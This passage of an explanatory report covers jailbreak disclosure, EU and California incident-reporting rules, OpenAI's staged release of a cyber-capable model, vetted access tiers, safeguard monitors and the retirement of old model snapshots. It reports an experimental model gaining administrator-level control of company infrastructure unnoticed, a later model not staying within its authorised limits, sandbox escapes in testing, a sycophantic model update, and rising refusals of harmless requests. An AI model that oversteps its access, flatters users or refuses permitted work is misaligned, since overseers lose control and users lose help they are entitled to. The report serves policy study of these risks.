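4. When the period ends, it helps the researcher publish a suitable account and pays a bounty from a fund that the companies support.

The model for this is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. It has taken reports of software flaws since 1988. When one flaw affects several companies' products, it coordinates the repairs, and no single company can withhold the finding indefinitely.

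A clearinghouse for jailbreaks would face harder problems. Its files would contain working methods for getting help with weapons from several leading models, so they would attract thieves. It would need specialists who are allowed to handle such material to judge whether an answer about a nerve agent is accurate. It would also have to decide when to publish if one company fixes a jailbreak in two days and another takes two months. Publishing after the first fix would expose the slower company's users, but waiting for the slowest company would let it delay publication for everyone.

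The first practical step came in July 2026 with FLARE-AI, an open-source tool made by people from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford. It sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process, so researchers don't have to wait for a new organisation. But CERT/CC can't repair a hosted model, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that the project depends on the companies' willingness to take part.

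Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, can also share information about threats and weaknesses with each other under an agreement the Forum arranged. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like members to use it routinely to share jailbreak examples and fixes, and to publish how often they do so.

Sharing examples could be especially useful for the weaknesses that FAR.AI found. If Anthropic and OpenAI already block a technique that works on Gemini, Google might be able to use their training examples to build a similar defence much faster than it could alone. Companies may hesitate to share because good safeguards are a selling point, and because a collection of successful attacks would be dangerous if it leaked. The agreement does little for customers of companies that aren't members.

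Some improvements need no new institution. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask each company to accept reports all year, instead of for a month or two at a time, and to publish the standard it uses to judge them. Anthropic's severity scale, already public when they wrote, partly meets the second request, but only for cyberattacks. They also want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert. If the company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics.

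### What companies must report by law

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which supervises such models for the European Commission. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

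The Act's voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, adds deadlines for the first report. They run from the time when the company learns that its model was involved:

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
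| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

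California's definition covers four situations. The first two are death or injury resulting from unauthorised access to a model's weights or from the developer losing control of the model. The third is actual harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its own developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

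A jailbreak alone doesn't normally count as an incident under either law. Suppose a researcher gets a model to explain how to make a chemical weapon, and tells only the company. No one has been harmed, and the researcher, not the model, got around the controls, so the company would have no duty to file an incident report with EU or California regulators. The same applies to the 697 universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI found in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

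If someone used the same jailbreak to carry out an attack, the provider might have to report it, depending on the damage. It would first have to learn that its model was used. An attacker may save the answers and use them weeks later, after the provider has deleted its logs, and the police may never find out which model produced them. Because reporting deadlines start when the provider becomes aware of an incident, a provider that looks harder for misuse will have more to report.

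Another provision of the European Code could apply to a jailbreak before anyone is harmed. Signatories give the AI Office a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable, and they must update it if they have reason to believe that something has seriously undermined that explanation. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could do so if the company had relied on its safeguards to keep the risk low. But the company first judges whether the jailbreak is that serious, and the Code doesn't require it to tell the public or the person who reported the problem.

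## Releasing GPT-6 Astra in stages

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra, a model it had not yet released. Critical is the top level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to rate dangerous abilities. A model reaches this level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

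On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. In the company's own tests, Astra escaped from a hardened browser's sandbox, the sealed area where a browser runs code from websites, and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra also solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges set by Irregular, an outside security company, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

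OpenAI released the model on 3 September, after several weeks of delay. It did not offer every customer the same abilities.

### Who got Astra first

OpenAI's staff were the first to use Astra. The company required the model to pass alignment tests before internal use, restricted it for a period, and then made it more widely available to staff as a coding agent. An automated monitor watched all of the model's tool use and alerted people who could stop it. Internal use has its own risks. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*, an experimental version of Astra gained administrator-level control over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure during testing, and staff did not notice immediately.

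Outside customers got access in this order:

1. A small group of alpha testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.
2. On 3 September, a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, got the model.
3. Paying ChatGPT users and API developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).
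4. OpenAI planned to extend the advanced cyber abilities to more defenders later, through a tier called Daybreak Blue.

The Daybreak organisations had early access, but according to the system card, they started with the full production safeguards against cyber misuse.

### What the public version refuses

Outside the vetted programmes, OpenAI blocks large-scale vulnerability research by agents and the development of chained exploits, which combine several flaws into one attack. In biology, it blocks some help with laboratory work that could serve either medicine or weapons, such as troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus.

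The system card compares how many security tasks each model completed with and without Daybreak Blue:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue | Astra | Astra with Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof-of-concept exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a system to test it) | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Astra is much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the version available to ordinary customers completed slightly fewer of these offensive tasks than Sol did.

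If a classifier that reads the model's internal activity detects signs that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a second check examines the answer. The user sees either a pause or a block.

In OpenAI's test of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Astra complied with the other 8.5%. OpenAI ran the test on the model without its classifiers, so neither figure measures an attacker's chances against the live product.

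The comparison also favours Astra because attacker models wrote the prompts specifically to get past earlier GPT models. On the evaluation's high-risk biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and Astra refused 97.3%. However, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so Astra could not have passed just by learning that attacker's prompts.

The stricter safeguards affected harmless work too. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but also 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that Astra handles harmful requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones. That may be true across all subjects, but in biology, unnecessary refusals also rose slightly in OpenAI's own tests.

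OpenAI had warned that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Some interruptions come from a monitor that looks for unauthorised actions by the model. ChatGPT users can sometimes review a paused task and continue, but for API customers the task stops. OpenAI does not run this monitor on Chat Completions, an older interface, because the model can't reason and use tools at the same time there.

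### How Daybreak admits vetted users

Daybreak has two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends Blue for most defenders, who need to find vulnerabilities, review code, analyse malware and check that patches work. Red gives access to models trained specifically for cybersecurity, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, which can also develop exploit chains and refuses fewer risky requests.

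An organisation applies for its whole team, while an individual has to verify their identity and request access. Individuals who don't also turn on Advanced Account Security get the ordinary version instead of Blue. The requirement addresses a weakness of vetting, since an attacker who steals a trusted account gets its privileges without having to jailbreak anything. OpenAI is also taking steps to restrict access from high-risk countries and organisations.

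With Blue, OpenAI still monitors vetted users of Astra and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help. In a separate test of advanced cyber requests, Astra with Blue fully completed only 3.5% of tasks. For Astra, The Next Web therefore goes too far in describing Blue as offering general-purpose models with the system-level cyber guardrails removed.

Vetting can establish who somebody is and what work they say they do, but it can't ensure that each request stays within that work. A penetration tester with permission to attack one bank could use the same model against another. OpenAI includes this kind of misuse in its threat model, along with stolen accounts and harmful projects that a user splits into permitted steps across several sessions.

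### What would widen or narrow access

OpenAI says it will allow more advanced defensive work as its safeguards become more precise and it gains stronger ways to verify users and hold them accountable. It sets no numerical condition for this, such as a maximum false positive rate or a number of months without a serious jailbreak. Outsiders therefore can't tell how close a wider release is, or whether competition influenced the timing.

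If an account looks risky, OpenAI can watch it more closely, ask the user to apply for a vetted programme, restrict some abilities or ban the account. OpenAI also trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary that it can turn on for selected accounts. These accounts then lose most of the dual-use help that the standard policy allows.

This gives OpenAI an option between leaving an account alone and banning it. OpenAI can make the model refuse more requests from one customer immediately, without training a new version or affecting anyone else. But honest security researchers are among the people most likely to trigger these extra refusals. OpenAI admits that account-level enforcement is imprecise and directs these researchers to Daybreak.

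### How a staged rollout works

OpenAI released Astra to different groups of customers in turn. Software companies also stage releases by share of traffic, and a provider can combine the two methods:

1. Internal use. Staff use the new version for ordinary work, while testers attack it. The provider fixes problems before any customer sees them.
2. A small share of traffic. The provider sends perhaps 1% of accounts to the new version and compares their errors, delays, refusals and complaints with everyone else's. Each account stays on one version, so that users don't see the model change between messages.
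3. Vetted users. Known customers try the abilities that carry most risk, under closer monitoring and often with a direct way to report problems.
4. General release. The provider raises the share of traffic in steps, perhaps to 5%, 25% and then 100%, and pauses after each step to check the results.
5. Rollback. If something goes wrong, the provider sends traffic back to the previous version, which it has kept ready to run.

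A small share of traffic is good at revealing accidental faults. Suppose a fault affects 1 in 10,000 requests at random. The chance that a single request avoids it is 0.9999, so the chance that 30,000 requests all avoid it is

*0.9999³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05*

A fault that occurs on average once in 10,000 requests has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 30,000 requests. The same rule of thumb applies to other rare faults: a 95% chance requires about three times as many requests as the number in which the fault appears once on average. A provider that receives 10 million requests a day and sends 1% of them to the new version would reach 30,000 in just over seven hours. A group of vetted customers who together send 1,000 requests a day would need a month.

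The fault also has to be noticeable. A crash shows up in the logs immediately, but if only 1 user in 20 reports a subtly wrong answer, the provider needs about 600,000 requests for the same chance of getting a report.

OpenAI had a problem of this second kind in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. According to OpenAI's account at the time, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the small number of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI took about two days to recognise the problem after the full release on 25 April. It first made a quick change to the system prompt, then on 28 April began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

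The trial failed to catch the flattery even though it was common. Flattery tends to please people, so the trial's measure of success counted it as an improvement.

Rolling back works best when the old version has no serious problems. If a provider withdraws an updated classifier because it blocks too many harmless requests, it may also re-enable the jailbreaks that the update had stopped. Controlling the model and the classifiers separately is safer because the provider can roll back one and keep the other.

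### Why a quiet trial says little about jailbreaks

The calculation for accidental faults assumes that each request has the same small chance of failing, which isn't true of jailbreaks. A prompt that breaks the safeguards may never occur in a billion ordinary requests, because ordinary users have no reason to write it, but it may work every time once an attacker has found it.

A small trial may not reach any attackers. If a provider gives 1% of accounts the new version, an attacker with one account has only a 1% chance of getting it. Vetted customers are even less likely to look for jailbreaks, because they have passed an identity check and would lose their access if OpenAI caught them attacking the model. After general release, thousands of people can start looking for jailbreaks on the same day.

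Deliberate attempts to break a model can find much more than ordinary use does. In April 2026, UK AISI jailbroke GPT-5.5 in six hours, and the same number of people using it normally for that long would almost certainly have found nothing.

Releasing a model in stages still helps with jailbreaks, because if somebody finds one early, fewer people can misuse it and the provider knows who most of them are. The provider can also have testers attack the system before the general release. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6, continuing its safeguard tests during a limited preview.

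OpenAI tested the complete Astra system by retrying jailbreaks from earlier models, varying them systematically and searching automatically for new ones. The old jailbreaks and their variants produced no successful exploits on OpenAI's benchmark. The automated search found new jailbreaks that got help with exploit development, and OpenAI then addressed them. One part of this work used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. OpenAI reported over 700,000 GPU-hours for GPT-5.6, but the Astra estimate covers only part of the testing, so the lower number does not show that OpenAI put in less effort.

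Four private organisations also attacked the safeguards and could see which layer had blocked each attempt. OpenAI reports that they found no jailbreak that both produced content its policies forbid and left the model able to do the task well. They may therefore have found weaker jailbreaks. The card does not name the organisations or give the hours they spent, so their result is hard to compare with the six hours for GPT-5.5.

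### Whether anyone retested GPT-5.5

UK AISI successfully attacked GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then made a repair. UK AISI could not verify the final version, so it has not publicly confirmed that the repair stopped the attack. CNAS's account, written two months after the attack, mentions neither the repair nor a retest.

FAR.AI's clean result for GPT-5.5 in July is only a partial check. The test left out adaptive attacks, so UK AISI's jailbreak could still have worked on the version FAR.AI tested.

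OpenAI has described its changes to the next models more clearly than its changes to GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's internal activity for signs of cyber misuse, and improved protection against universal jailbreaks found by its automated searches. The model's own refusal rate on the later set of cyber jailbreaks barely changed, from 57% for GPT-5.5 to 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference within the margin of error. Most of the improvement between the two models must therefore have come from the surrounding system. With Astra, OpenAI concentrated on strengthening the model itself.

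UK AISI broke GPT-5.6's safeguards too, but when Astra launched there was no published result from the institute on whether it could break Astra's. Astra's system card describes jailbreak tests by OpenAI and the four private organisations, and SecureBio's tests of refusals, but no attempt by UK AISI to break the safeguards. The institute did examine whether people could follow Astra's reasoning, but had too little time to finish that work.

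### Government testing before release

The US government tests new models before release under an executive order of 2 June 2026, and companies take part voluntarily. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that Astra went through the White House's review and that officials did not ask for changes to its safety measures, according to Yeni Şafak.

This is weak evidence that the safeguards work. It comes from the company under review, and Altman isn't reported to have said whether officials tried to jailbreak Astra or how long they had. Officials might also have asked for no changes because they had no agreed standard to apply. A public summary of the tests would be much more useful to customers.

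The review is voluntary, but companies may feel pressure to accept it. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed its export controls on Claude Fable 5. A company that skips testing now knows that the government can act after release, which would hurt the company far more than testing would.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement for the companies to police themselves. Auditing a company's procedures is also different from having a tester spend a week attacking a model.

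OpenAI has separate voluntary agreements with CAISI and UK AISI, under which both have tested its safeguards. The results depend on how early OpenAI provides the model. If a government tester finds a universal jailbreak the day before launch, the company must either delay the release or ship a repair that nobody outside has checked, as happened with GPT-5.5.

### From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra

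On 22 September OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It rated both High for cyber risk, one level below Critical, and gave them the same safeguards as GPT-5.6. The two models' own refusals were less robust than Astra's in some subjects. For example, Luna refused 73.8% of the high-risk biology jailbreaks, while Astra refused 97.3%.

A week later, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, a fault that did not require a jailbreak. The shelved release is the clearest case in this series of the internal stage preventing a release. OpenAI went ahead with smaller models from the same generation, including GPT-6.1 Sol.

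On 5 November, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber for vetted defenders. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as finding and confirming exploitable flaws while staying within the scope researchers set. Twelve days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol to the public.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* argues that this let anyone buy abilities that OpenAI had just restricted to approved teams, and that banks must now assume attackers have the same tools as defenders. The conclusion about banks follows only if attackers can get past the public models' safeguards. Those models may have underlying abilities comparable to GPT-6 Cyber's, but they refuse many requests that it accepts.

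OpenAI narrowed vetted access with GPT-6.2. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes the new system card, which reserves reduced cybersecurity refusals for a smaller group approved for Daybreak Red. With GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Blue approval had been enough to unlock most proof-of-concept exploits.

The same card supports part of PYMNTS's worry. OpenAI found that both new models were less resistant to jailbreaks, so it adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. thezvi describes the problem as only partly mitigated. Training had improved the models at many tasks but undone some of the earlier work on refusals. A regression test caught the loss, but customers would have been wrong to assume that each new version was safer than the last.

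The safeguards also have to contain stronger hacking abilities than in earlier models. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI spent five months building a simulated company network and expected it to defeat every model released in 2026. Without its public guardrails, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. A typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

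Someone with a jailbreak that keeps working for 15 hours might get a serious attack for a few hundred dollars. UK AISI's result doesn't show that such a jailbreak exists for GPT-6.2 Astra, but it shows why a short test of single questions would be inadequate. It also shows that withdrawing GPT-6.2 Astra would not remove this ability from the market while customers could still use GPT-6 Astra.

### Old snapshots and their retirement

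Companies that build products on a model often don't want the newest version. A hospital may have spent months checking that one version summarises patient records correctly, and even a better model could change the format or emphasis of the summaries. Snapshots let customers keep using the same version. Without one, they may find that a model has changed under the same name. For example, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists October 2026 updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, only weeks after their launch.

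OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, but this did not improve GPT-5.6 Sol, so customers who stayed with Sol still had its weaker refusals. OpenAI could retrain Sol, but it would no longer be the version that customers had checked.

Keeping an old snapshot available for even a few customers leaves its weakness open to anyone with an account, because each API request specifies a model and an attacker can choose the weakest one available. This is true even if 98% of traffic has moved to a repaired version.

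A single classifier that reads only the text of questions and answers can protect every snapshot. Classifiers that read a model's internal activity are harder to share because the patterns in that activity differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes them separately for each one. Every snapshot it keeps available therefore adds to the work of responding to a new jailbreak.

Even a shared classifier reduces the stability that customers wanted. A new classifier may block a question about overdoses that the hospital's unchanged model answered the day before. Providers could reduce unexpected blocks by first running the classifier on old snapshots in observation mode, where it only records what it would have blocked, though they may not have time to do this for a severe jailbreak.

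Retiring the snapshot removes the weakness completely, provided the successor doesn't share it. Customers need notice so that they can test a replacement, and a lower price can persuade them to move sooner. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than GPT-6 Astra.

If a weakness needs a response before the retirement date, the provider can close the old snapshot to new accounts and keep it running for customers who already depend on it. It can also set a stricter classifier threshold for that snapshot only. The hospital would get more false alarms, but it would have time to check the new model before the provider retires the old one.
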